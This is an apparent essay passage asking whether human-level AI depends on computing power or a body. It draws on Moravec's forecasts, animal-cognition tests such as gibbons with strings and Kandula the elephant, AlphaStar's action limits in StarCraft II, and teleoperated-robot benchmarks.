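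Hanson had two objections. He first asked whose computer mattered. If faster computers drive progress, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and sacking the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would achieve full AI in year 20, when the workstations became fast enough. Ten researchers who spent the whole budget on supercomputers would have enough computing power in year 14, but he doubted they would succeed, because ten people could not get through enough trial and error. Moravec thus granted that computing power is not enough even in his own model, since somebody also has to find out what works.

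Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess, vision and speech, came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the limit. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson asked why faster hardware should help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson pressed him on how a machine would acquire that knowledge, Moravec agreed that bigger systems would require far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a large robot industry would supply them.

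Moravec preferred robots because their designers have to deal with the hard parts of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world or putting results into effect there. Computers constantly interact with people anyway, so they can rely on human intelligence for these parts, but for robots "the hard parts are front and center".

Here Moravec concedes part of the case for a body. When chess computers ranked in the top 100, a person looked at the board, typed in the opponent's move, read the computer's reply and moved the piece. By Moravec's own account, seeing and handling the pieces was the harder part of the job. The ranking was a fair measure of a computer's chess, but not of its ability to play at a physical board without help. The comparison claim therefore holds for any task that includes the physical steps. His remark also lends some support to the learning claim, because a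 faster processor doesn't provide information about the world, which somebody or something still has to collect.

That was all Moravec conceded. He still saw the hard parts as computing problems, and he thought a robot was a good place to work on them because customers would notice at once if it failed. He did not say that a machine is less intelligent because it gets its data from people. An astronomer who has never operated a telescope is not a worse thinker because colleagues send her the images. Moravec's view therefore gives no support to the constitution claim.

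Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Toruń, Poland, was surprised at Moravec's emphasis on speed, because an earlier AI project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second and not much had come of it. Duch listed problems that speed alone would not solve, including how to represent complex knowledge, how to build up common sense, and "the importance of the embodiment". He said that speed and proper structure were the two necessary conditions.

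Moravec replied to Duch by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a hundred million. The mouse is a good counterexample to the view that a body is enough, since it has a capable body but not human intelligence. It is no evidence against Duch's claim that speed is not enough, because a mouse's brain is too small to test that claim. Duch only named embodiment as a problem and gave no argument that a machine needs it.

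### A robot as capable as a lizard

In the same reply to Duch, Moravec made a forecast about robots that is easier to check. He wanted to develop them in stages that roughly followed the evolution of vertebrates, and he expected the first stage, robots that perceive and move as well as a lizard, by 2010.

Moravec did not define a test, but his 1991 paper describes a reptile-like generation of robots for roughly 2000 to 2010. He wrote that they should move efficiently over flat ground and safely over rough ground and stairs, find objects nearby, and handle most of them. Their uses would include cleaning bathrooms, weeding lawns, tuning up cars and cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. No lizard could do some of these things, but lizards are also very good at running over rocks and catching insects.

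By 2010 the result was mixed at best. Roboticists had made great progress with driving, but no robot could yet tidy the messy bedroom in William Uther's answer to Kruel, a task that mostly involves finding and handling objects. People could buy a robot that vacuumed the floor, but not one that cleaned the bathroom and then made dinner.

By Moravec's own estimates, a shortage of computing power cannot explain the failure. In 1991 he had specified 1,000 MIPS for these robots. In his 1998 paper, he wrote that 500 MIPS was available to a single robotics program and that this was doubling every year, so researchers were about a year away from the requirement. He also estimated in that paper that finding objects in clutter would require 10,000 MIPS. At the same rate of growth, researchers would have had that much by about 2003, years before 2010.

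Someone who thinks computing power determines how fast AI progresses could say that Moravec underestimated how much computing a lizard does. They may well be right, since he had only rough comparisons to go on. But if they raise their estimate of the power required after every missed milestone, no failure can count against their view. It can be tested only if someone fixes the estimate in advance, as Moravec did.

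### Better algorithms on the same hardware

Moravec estimated the speed a machine needs to run the right program. Producing that program also takes computing. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. In 1998, Moravec expected large computers at the factory to process the training data and copy the results into thousands of cheaper robots. But he thought nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a computer for AI, because nobody saw enough need for it. By 2020, training a leading system could cost $100 million, according to a report that Carlsmith quotes. Companies now spend such sums mainly on programs without bodies.

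Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude language models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A machine running at the speed Moravec estimated for a brain would need about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. At that speed, a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²³ operations in its life, roughly a thousandth of the number used to train a model with close to 10²⁶.

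Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms for the models' strength on this budget. He thought the amount of computing used in training was not enough to show what a model can do. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms for much of the recent improvement, but called computing power an important foundation for research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure covers every stage of training, though a reader replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

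Models have also become more capable while their pretraining loss barely changed. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, measures how well a language model can compress text after the first stage of its training. In a second stage, the model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons show that ability depends heavily on how developers use their computing power. They don't show that ability rose without more of it, because the second stage uses computing power too.

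All this counts against defining human-level AI by computing power. By Moravec's 1998 estimate, a single V100 would have qualified in 2020, even with no software on it. If the threshold were raised to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand V100s would qualify in the same way. To avoid this, the definition would have to require the right software. The only way to tell whether software is right is to see what the machine can do, so the definition would then depend entirely on ability.

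A machine with less computing power than a brain doesn't necessarily fall short of human level, either. Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing power that would be enough, and stressed that the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power but does arithmetic better than any person. If a machine has as much computing power as a brain and still can't do something people do, the likely reasons are its program, memory, training or equipment.

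A distant supercomputer that matches the brain's processing power is not human-level on that basis alone, because it also needs a suitable program. A body would not make up for the lack of one. If an engineer put the same computer, with no program, inside a perfect robot, the robot would stand still.

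## How psychologists compare animals with different bodies

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, cannot give their subjects the same body. A pigeon has no hands, and an elephant picks things up with its trunk. Researchers have sometimes mistaken an animal's physical limits for a lack of intelligence. A well-known example involves gibbons, small apes that swing through the trees with long, hooked hands.

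The primatologist Frans de Waal told Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, about an experiment that underestimated gibbons because it didn't suit their hands. Experimenters laid out several strings, one of them tied to food, to see whether an animal would pick up the right one. Other primates solved the problem, but the gibbons did nothing, so the experimenters judged them less intelligent. Benjamin Beck suspected that the problem was the gibbons' hands, which are good for hanging from branches but bad for picking up string. When he rearranged the strings so that gibbons could grab them, the gibbons did as well as the other species. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* also credits Beck, but describes the failed task as pulling in a banana with a stick, which likewise suited other animals' hands.

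In Beck's 1967 experiments, the gibbons solved every rope problem he gave them, but they also repeatedly pulled ropes with no food attached, according to Kopsch and Geissmann (2023) in *A cooperation experiment with white-handed gibbons (Hylobates lar)*. They may simply have learned that pulling ropes gets them food. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* (2024) explains that an animal can succeed at such tasks without understanding them, for example by going for the nearest food or by continuing to pull because it sees the food coming closer. Beck's change therefore shows that the gibbons' earlier failure was poor evidence of low intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood how strings work.

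### An elephant and a plastic cube

Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. They put fruit out of reach behind bars and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None used a stick to get the fruit, although all three handled the sticks well enough to scratch themselves and pry at doors.

The researchers then moved outdoors and hung a branch baited with fruit above trunk height. They again provided sticks, and also something to stand on. The two adult females had an aluminium tub, and Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube he already knew as a toy. For six sessions Kandula reached for the fruit and failed to get it. In the seventh he walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used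 the cube nine times to reach food and other things. When the researchers hid the cube, he found it, and when they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he stood on the tyre.

Foerder and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on the sticks. An elephant finds food by smelling and feeling with the tip of its trunk. Gripping a stick curls the tip backwards and may close it, which would make the food harder to sense. The explanation is plausible, and a large review of tool use by elephants had found only one case of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk. But the researchers did not test it directly, for example by offering a stick for a task that requires no smelling, such as pressing a distant button for a reward.

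The trunk also does not explain why the two females never moved the tub in 28 sessions, even though keepers had trained them to stand on it and to push large objects. Kandula's success refutes the claim that elephants cannot solve this kind of problem, but one success among three elephants is weak evidence about how elephants in general compare with chimpanzees.

### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail turned doubts of this kind into a general hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He denied that any of these species has a mental mechanism the others lack, or uses a shared mechanism more efficiently. He called these qualitative and quantitative differences, respectively.

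When one species outscored another, Macphail thought the cause might be a contextual variable, meaning anything other than intelligence that affects the score. Bitterman had introduced the idea in 1965 to explain why fish did badly at a learning task. His examples were the demands a test makes on the senses and movement, how hungry the animal is, and how much it wants the reward. If such variables can explain any difference in scores, as Macphail in effect argued, then no difference proves that one species is more intelligent than another.

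Most of his colleagues disliked the hypothesis. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two of them called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". The field survived, partly because researchers who suspect that a contextual variable is affecting their results can often change it and test the animals again.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a matching task used with pigeons. A bird sees a sample, such as a circle, along with two choices, and gets food for pecking the choice that matches. It might learn to pick whatever is the same as the sample, or just memorise the displays. To find out which, the experimenter switches to new shapes or colours. Chimpanzees and monkeys did well after the switch, but in early studies pigeons mostly did not.

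One research group then varied how often a pigeon had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times did well with new stimuli, but birds that pecked it once or not at all failed. When the sample and the choices appear together, a pigeon seems to treat the display as one picture. Another group required 20 pecks, but their pigeons still failed until they trained with three stimuli instead of two. A bird training with two stimuli has only 4 displays to memorise (2 samples × 1 wrong choice × 2 positions), while a bird training with three has 12 (3 × 2 × 2). After both changes, the pigeons' scores were indistinguishable from monkeys' scores, and both species failed the same harder version of the test.

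Colombo and Scarf found similar explanations for differences on other tasks. Pigeons that had learned to peck four items in a fixed order had seemed not to know which of the two middle items came first. They did badly when the experimenters suddenly replaced the whole task with pairs of items. But when the middle pair appeared only occasionally among the usual trials, all four birds got it right most of the time.

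These adjustments have little to do with beaks or eyes, however. Monkeys needed only two stimuli and one response to the sample, and when one learner needs many more examples than others, that usually suggests a difference in ability. Colombo and Scarf partly agree. They accept Macphail's view that species don't differ qualitatively in intelligence, but they think species do differ quantitatively, mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the test.

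Changing a test can make up for the limits of an animal's body, but it can also supply part of the solution. An experimenter could find out which by giving the changed test to the species that was already doing well. Chimpanzees can pick up a string from the floor, so moving the strings to suit gibbons should barely raise the chimpanzees' scores. If their scores rise as much as the gibbons' do, the new arrangement has made the problem itself easier. For this comparison to work, the strings would have to be tangled enough that chimpanzees sometimes failed the original test.

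### Can anyone refute it?

The main criticism of Macphail's hypothesis is that no result could count against it. He saw the difficulty himself, writing that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables". A defender can always suggest another variable, however many an experimenter rules out. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021), a sympathetic paper, accepts that it may be impossible to show the hypothesis false, but credits it with inspiring a lot of informative research.

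Lack of motivation is especially hard to rule out when an animal fails a test. Kopsch and Geissmann built an apparatus that delivered food only if two gibbons pulled ropes at the same time. In training, three gibbons learned to pull a single rope, and the best of them succeeded in 190 of 202 trials. When one gibbon had to pull two rope ends at once, she succeeded in only 105 of 333 trials. No pair cooperated in any of the 66 test sessions. The researchers could not tell whether the gibbons lacked the ability, found the apparatus confusing or lost interest once a single pull stopped working.

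De Waal told Mirsky about a task in which animals had to tell objects apart by touch. Monkeys did 100 or 200 trials perfectly well. His two young chimpanzees did 10 or 20 perfectly and then wanted to play, so their overall results were worse. De Waal argued that they did worse because they were more intelligent. He may be right, but if a low score can be a sign of high intelligence, scores can't show which species is more intelligent. It would be safer to compare only the first 20 trials, when both species were still trying.

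Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, conclude from recent studies of birds that intelligence varies between species, contrary to Macphail's hypothesis. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (2020) mentions a task in which animals sort pictures by a rule about a single feature. Paying attention to that feature speeds up monkeys and other primates, but not pigeons. If researchers compare each animal's speed on this task with its own speed on another sorting task using the same equipment, poor eyesight or weak hunger cannot easily explain the pattern, because either would affect both tasks.

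A researcher can also name in advance a circumstance that might explain a difference between species, change it, and accept the difference as real if it persists. The psychologist Chaz Firestone gives an example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Chimpanzees who grow up hearing English do not learn to speak it, but that could be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Signing suited his body, but he still learned far fewer signs and short phrases than children with similar experience, and he never mastered the grammar.

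### Matching the bodies or adapting the test

The researchers in these studies changed the test to suit the animal and did not try to give the animals equal bodies. Beck moved the strings, Foerder and colleagues supplied a cube, and Nim's teachers changed the language. Birds can take string-pulling tests too. *Bajan Birds Pull Strings* (Audet, Ducatez and Lefebvre, 2016) describes how they pull the string up with the beak and hold each length under a foot. Firestone makes the same point about rewards. Experimenters give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because paying them all in dollars would be equal treatment but would reveal nothing about rats.

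Monkeys and pigeons have very different equipment, yet the matching test compares them about as fairly as any test could. This counts against the comparison claim as it stands. A weaker claim still holds, which is that each agent's equipment must be good enough not to limit its score on the task. The theorem-proving data centre meets this condition with its text channel alone.

The weaker claim still rules out many comparisons. Beck could adapt his test because knowing which string leads to the food is separate from being able to pick up the string. Other abilities are harder to separate from the body. De Waal mentions bats, which find their way by listening for echoes, and nobody can rearrange a bat's task to suit human ears without changing what it tests. Clearing a table is somewhere in between. An experimenter could ask the data centre to describe in writing which dishes it would stack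 and in what order, then compare its plan with a person's. That would test planning but leave out gripping a wet glass, which is a large part of the skill, and no experiment can decide whether the grip should count towards intelligence.

Adapted tests also give a separate result for each task. De Waal thinks asking whether he is smarter than an octopus is as silly as asking whether a rose is a better plant than an oak. Colombo and Scarf likewise prefer to measure specific abilities. Calling a machine human-level is the kind of overall judgment these researchers avoid, and giving the machine a body would not make that judgment easier.

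### Treating machines like infants and chimpanzees

Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines should adopt the same habits. He relies on an old distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. In experiments, for example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about falling objects. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but only because they have poor control of their hands.

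His examples come mostly from programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the program labels it a dog. The program receives the exact numbers in the image file, while a person looks at a screen with imperfect eyes. Despite this difference in input, many researchers took the mistake as proof that machines see very differently from people. One group of researchers passed the images through a simulated retina before the program processed them. The alterations that still fooled the program also made the cat look like a dog to people, at least when they saw the picture only briefly.

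Experimenters can also restrict people in the same way as a program. One program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "stripes", labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

Both of these experiments make the equipment more equal, which psychologists rarely attempt with animals. Adding a retina to a program is far easier than giving a gibbon new hands. Firestone also recommends adapting the test when equal conditions are impossible or pointless. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses below a certain size. Programs' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces. This looked like a fundamental difference, but researchers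 had selected the pieces by testing people. When another group selected pieces by testing a program, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

One difference survived these checks. Nine programs of a common type did little better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same, although they could learn whether one shape was inside another. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best program still failed after a million. Firestone concluded that the difference was deep, at least for programs of that design. That limit matters because even a failure that persists in a fair test is evidence only about the systems tested. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), for example, found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that a visual reasoning task may not require the feedback connections that earlier researchers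 had thought necessary.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, extend the argument to language models. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, which may contain several characters, so a common number such as 100 can arrive as a single symbol. This makes it hard to add 100100100 and 999999, because the digits do not line up. When researchers reduced the problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly. Tokens hindered the models in roughly the way that strings on the floor hindered the gibbons. Even a model without a body can therefore score lower because of how it receives information, and adding a robot arm would not fix this.

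Voudouris and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, was responding to cues his owner gave without realising it. Adapting a test for a machine carries the same risk, because a carefully worded prompt may contain part of the answer.

The human side of the comparison also needs checking. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Lampinen on why models and people should be tested under carefully matched conditions, and Hu and Frank on how a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities.

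The largest recent comparison of this kind is *CogGym* (2026), which converts 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 papers into a standard format and compares the answers of 50 language models with those of the people who took part. It measures R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. When the researchers compared one half of the people with the other half, they got 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger and newer models gave answers closer to people's, but they improved much more slowly here than in mathematics and programming.

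These figures measure how much a model resembles people, not how well it reasons. Firestone made a similar complaint about an earlier scoring system, on which a small child would probably rate as not very brain-like despite having a human brain. The figures also don't show why the models did worst on video. The models may reason badly about moving scenes or fail to take in the video properly. An experimenter could test which by giving a model an accurate written description of each video. If its answers moved much closer to people's, the video input was the main problem.

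## Giving people and machines the same equipment: StarCraft and remotely operated robots

Engineers who compare people with machines can often give both the same equipment instead of adapting the test. They can limit a game-playing program to roughly what human eyes and fingers can do, as DeepMind did with its program for the video game StarCraft II. They can also let a person control a robot in place of its own program. Robotics laboratories do this every day, mostly to collect training data, and some have compared the person's performance with the program's.

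### AlphaStar's ten wins

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases, train armies and try to destroy each other. They act at the same time, so a player who gives orders faster gets more done. A person sees one part of the map at a time through a movable view called the camera, and gives orders with a mouse and keyboard.

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, and won all ten. Komincz was playing the race, or side, he specialises in, but Wünsch was not. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program received a list of all the units its side could see anywhere on the map, instead of looking at a screen, and sent its orders directly to the game. Its opponents had to spend time and attention moving the camera.

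Many viewers complained that AlphaStar had won through superhuman control. DeepMind disagreed, pointing out that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average.

These averages don't show what the actions were for, as Korzekwa (2019) found when he reviewed the recorded games for AI Impacts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against Komincz, Komincz averaged 615 actions a minute over his fastest five seconds, and AlphaStar averaged 495 over its own. But Komincz's burst came early in the game, when he was flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved almost nothing. AlphaStar's burst came during the battle that probably decided the game, and its actions were precise and useful.

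Korzekwa then looked at combat alone. In 15 games between other professionals, he found no one who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute over five seconds of fighting. In its five games against Komincz, AlphaStar exceeded 400 on fourteen occasions and 500 on six. He concluded that the program had probably won through speed, but warned that he was not an expert on the game and had judged by eye which actions belonged to a fight.

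DeepMind also pointed to a version of AlphaStar that used a camera and was almost as strong as the original on the company's internal rankings. This is some evidence that seeing the whole map was not decisive, but it is little evidence about speed, because DeepMind was testing the effect of the camera. Komincz beat the camera version in a live game on the day of the announcement. His win does not settle the matter either, because DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days and he had found a blatant flaw in how it managed its units.

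### The same game with a camera and a speed limit

DeepMind then put AlphaStar under tighter limits for a study that Nature published in October 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. The program now had to move a camera, and received only basic facts about enemy units outside the camera's view. A monitoring layer let through at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The program took about 110 milliseconds to respond to each image of the game, a delay that came from the network and computation and was not added deliberately. It also had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to a surprise.

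AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on the game's European server, against people who had agreed to the experiment. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 players. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. Wünsch, who advised DeepMind on the limits and is an author of the study, was rated about 6,336.

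The rating system estimates a player's chance of winning as Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, AlphaStar would win about 46 per cent of games against Wünsch with its best race and 19 per cent with its worst. It was therefore close to a professional's level, but it could not beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*.

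The limits may not be the only reason for the fall from ten straight wins, because the later program also had to learn three races and play on four maps, while the earlier one had played one race on one map. Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments that changed one thing at a time, which is a better test of the comparison claim. Using the camera made the program weaker, and so did a much lower cap on its actions. Surprisingly, raising the cap also made it weaker, possibly because the program then spent its training perfecting fights instead of learning varied strategies. These experiments measured its strength against other programs, so they cannot show how many more games it would have won against people if its actions had not been capped.

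AlphaStar's equipment clearly affected its score, and Korzekwa's complaint about the December matches was probably right. But superhuman speed cannot fully explain its ability, because AlphaStar still beat nearly everyone after DeepMind restricted it.

### What the limits left unequal

The camera and the cap are contextual variables in Macphail's sense, but DeepMind could not adjust every such variable. AlphaStar still received a list of units and their properties, while its opponents had to interpret a moving picture. The list included units hidden behind others and details a person has to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. AlphaStar also had no hand that could slip, and it could select units anywhere on the map. It could aim more accurately than people at places outside its camera view, though it was less accurate than they were within the view.

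Wünsch wrote that AlphaStar was better than humans in some respects and worse in others, and that the games felt "very fair". When he attacked in several places at once, AlphaStar, much like a person, did not always notice everything. He was not a neutral judge because he was part of the team, but he had also lost to the earlier version and could compare the two.

Even with these limits, AlphaStar had far more practice than a person could get. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, then trained for 44 days by playing huge numbers of games against versions of itself. An embodied definition that requires only comparable senses and limbs would ignore this difference, although it may matter more than whether the player uses a mouse.

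Some players think the argument about speed is misguided. A former semi-professional, replying to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on LessWrong, argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out what to do and do it very fast. A weak player needs seconds to find the next move, while a professional sees it almost at once. On this view, slowing AlphaStar down takes away part of the skill the game is supposed to test.

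This is right about the speed of thought but not about the speed of fingers, since arthritis doesn't make a strategist any worse at working out what her army should do. A cap on actions was meant to imitate the limits of human fingers, but it also restricts a program that thinks quickly, because counting actions doesn't distinguish fast thinking from fast fingers. Vinyals and colleagues accept that people don't agree on what makes such matches fair, so they asked professionals and the game's makers to help set the limits. Anyone who requires a machine to have equipment comparable to a human's must also decide which human limits belong to the body and which to the mind.

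### Putting a person in control of the robot

Researchers can also equalise the equipment by having a person work with a robot's motors and gripper. In teleoperation, the person controls the robot at a distance, for example by moving a second arm that the robot copies, or by wearing a headset and holding controllers.

If a person can fold a towel by operating a robot remotely but the robot's own program cannot, the arms are good enough and the program is at fault. If neither can fold the towel, the problem may be the arms, the controls or the operator. A success is therefore more informative than a failure, because success by either a person or a program shows that the robot's body can do the task.

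In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) made this comparison using a robot arm with a simple two-fingered gripper. The task was to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. He tested four programs that turn camera images into arm movements, all trained on the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations. The person supervising each run did not know which program was in control. *Introducing PhAIL*, the project's launch post, also gives a figure for people doing the task with their own hands.

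| Who or what moved the items | Items per hour | Share of items moved |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with bare hands | 1,331 | 100% |
| A person, operating the robot | 330 | 100% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 18 | 10.8% |

A person with bare hands was about 21 times as fast as the best program. The teleoperation row separates this gap into two parts. People were 4 times slower when they worked through the robot, and the best program was another 5 times slower than people operating the same robot. Arkhangelskiy's own measure, which also penalises a program for items it drops or never moves, puts the best program at about 7 times slower than the operator.

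The programs also performed worse after small changes. When the experimenters moved a camera so that one bin blocked its view of the other, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. But Arkhangelskiy used each program's standard training recipe, and careful tuning would probably have raised the scores. He tested one arm on one kind of task, and says the rankings only illustrate his method.

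If a data centre controlled this arm with one of these programs, it would have the same equipment as the operator and still be much worse at the job, so a lack of hands could not explain its poor score. This is the fair comparison that an objector to the remote supercomputer asks for.

### Programs that keep up with their operators

On narrower tasks, programs have done much better. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robots on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and boxes, unscrewing, and loading and emptying an orange juicer. The programs first learned to imitate teleoperated demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 45.3 per cent with flat images and 67.8 per cent with three-dimensional data. The researchers then trained the programs on the results of the robots' own attempts, rewarding success and, on most tasks, penalising wasted time. Most of this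 training took place between attempts, and it raised the average to 91.8 per cent. After a short final stage of practice, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test trials and matched or beat expert operators for speed. One robot served juice to customers in a shopping centre for about seven hours without a failure.

Lei and colleagues showed that a program can perform at least as well as the person who taught it. They trained for each task separately, though, so their results do not show that a robot could do an unfamiliar job.

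In *Teleopit* (2026), researchers used a humanoid robot to pick up a bottle and put it in a box. An operator succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two programs that learned from those successes succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts, which is too few attempts to tell whether their success rates differ from the operator's. However, both programs were repeating a single task in the place where they had learned it.

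A program that learns by imitation also copies its teacher's slowness. *FreeSpeed* (2026) describes a way to change the speed of trained programs without retraining them. On four tasks with a real humanoid, the programs succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time at their normal speed and 94.0 per cent on average at six other settings, some slower and some faster. On some tasks the robot worked at nearly twice its normal speed. Its motors were already capable of this, so at least part of its slowness came from the way people taught it.

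### Delay, touch and practice

Teleoperation only approximates putting a human mind in a robot's body, because the person has to work through controls, and their score depends partly on how good those controls are. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), picking up a pen took a person about 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds through the best control system tested, although every attempt succeeded both ways. Folding a towel took 157 seconds with that system and 234 with a virtual-reality one.

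Operators are slow partly because of delay. They see the result of each movement late and, as Lei and colleagues note, tend to move slowly and cautiously to compensate. A program running on a computer beside the robot has less delay.

Most teleoperation also leaves the operator without normal touch, a state similar to having numb fingertips. When doctors numb people's fingertips, the people grip too hard, drop things more often and rely more on their eyes. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, built a system that measures where an object presses on a robot's finger and reproduces the pattern on the operator's fingertip with 32 tiny inflatable domes. Without being able to see what they were doing, twelve people used it to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart, and ten used it to roll a peg. Compared with feeling only the overall force, feeling the detailed pattern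 cut the average time by 46 per cent for the buttons and 33 per cent for the peg.

Kota and colleagues also trained two programs on the peg demonstrations. The one that learned from operators with detailed touch needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the other needed 19. Chance could explain that difference, but it is less likely to explain why the first program was also 29 per cent faster.

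Better controls can change what we conclude about a robot's body. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) introduces a system that let operators manipulate objects within a robot hand in ways that earlier systems did not allow. Anyone who saw people fail with the older controls might have blamed the hand. Operators also need practice, because a beginner's failure shows very little about what a robot can do.

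Delay, missing touch and lack of practice all make the operator perform worse. These handicaps strengthen the evidence that a program is below human level if it still loses to the operator, as in Arkhangelskiy's test, but they weaken the claim that a program has reached human level if it only draws. Lei and colleagues' robots may have won as much because the controls hampered the operators as because of the robots' own skill.

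Two other differences favour the operator. Many operators can see the robot and the objects with their own eyes, while the program has only cameras. A stricter test would show the operator only the camera images. The operator also has decades of experience handling things with a human body. If the learning claim is right, the program may fall short because it lacks that experience, even when it has the same equipment.

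A body can do more than either score shows. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people shared control of a real robot with a program and took over when they thought it necessary. Together they succeeded significantly more often than the program or the people alone, and the people intervened for less than half the time.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025 Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the current generation of humanoids would fail because they lacked a sense of touch. Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing manual work. Brooks called the belief that such machines would replace manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

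Programs learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from enormous amounts of data, which Brooks argues engineers had first put into a suitable form. The engineers relied on technologies such as the telephone, the camera and writing, which people had developed to record what humans hear, see and say, and to reproduce it elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip, and the hand and arm also sense stretching, vibration and force. A video of a hand at work records none of these sensations. Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data, and that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use.

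He illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies the human hand. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. She still lights the match, so the videos show that touch makes a person much faster and surer, but that the task is possible without it. However, she had learned to light matches with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video has never had.

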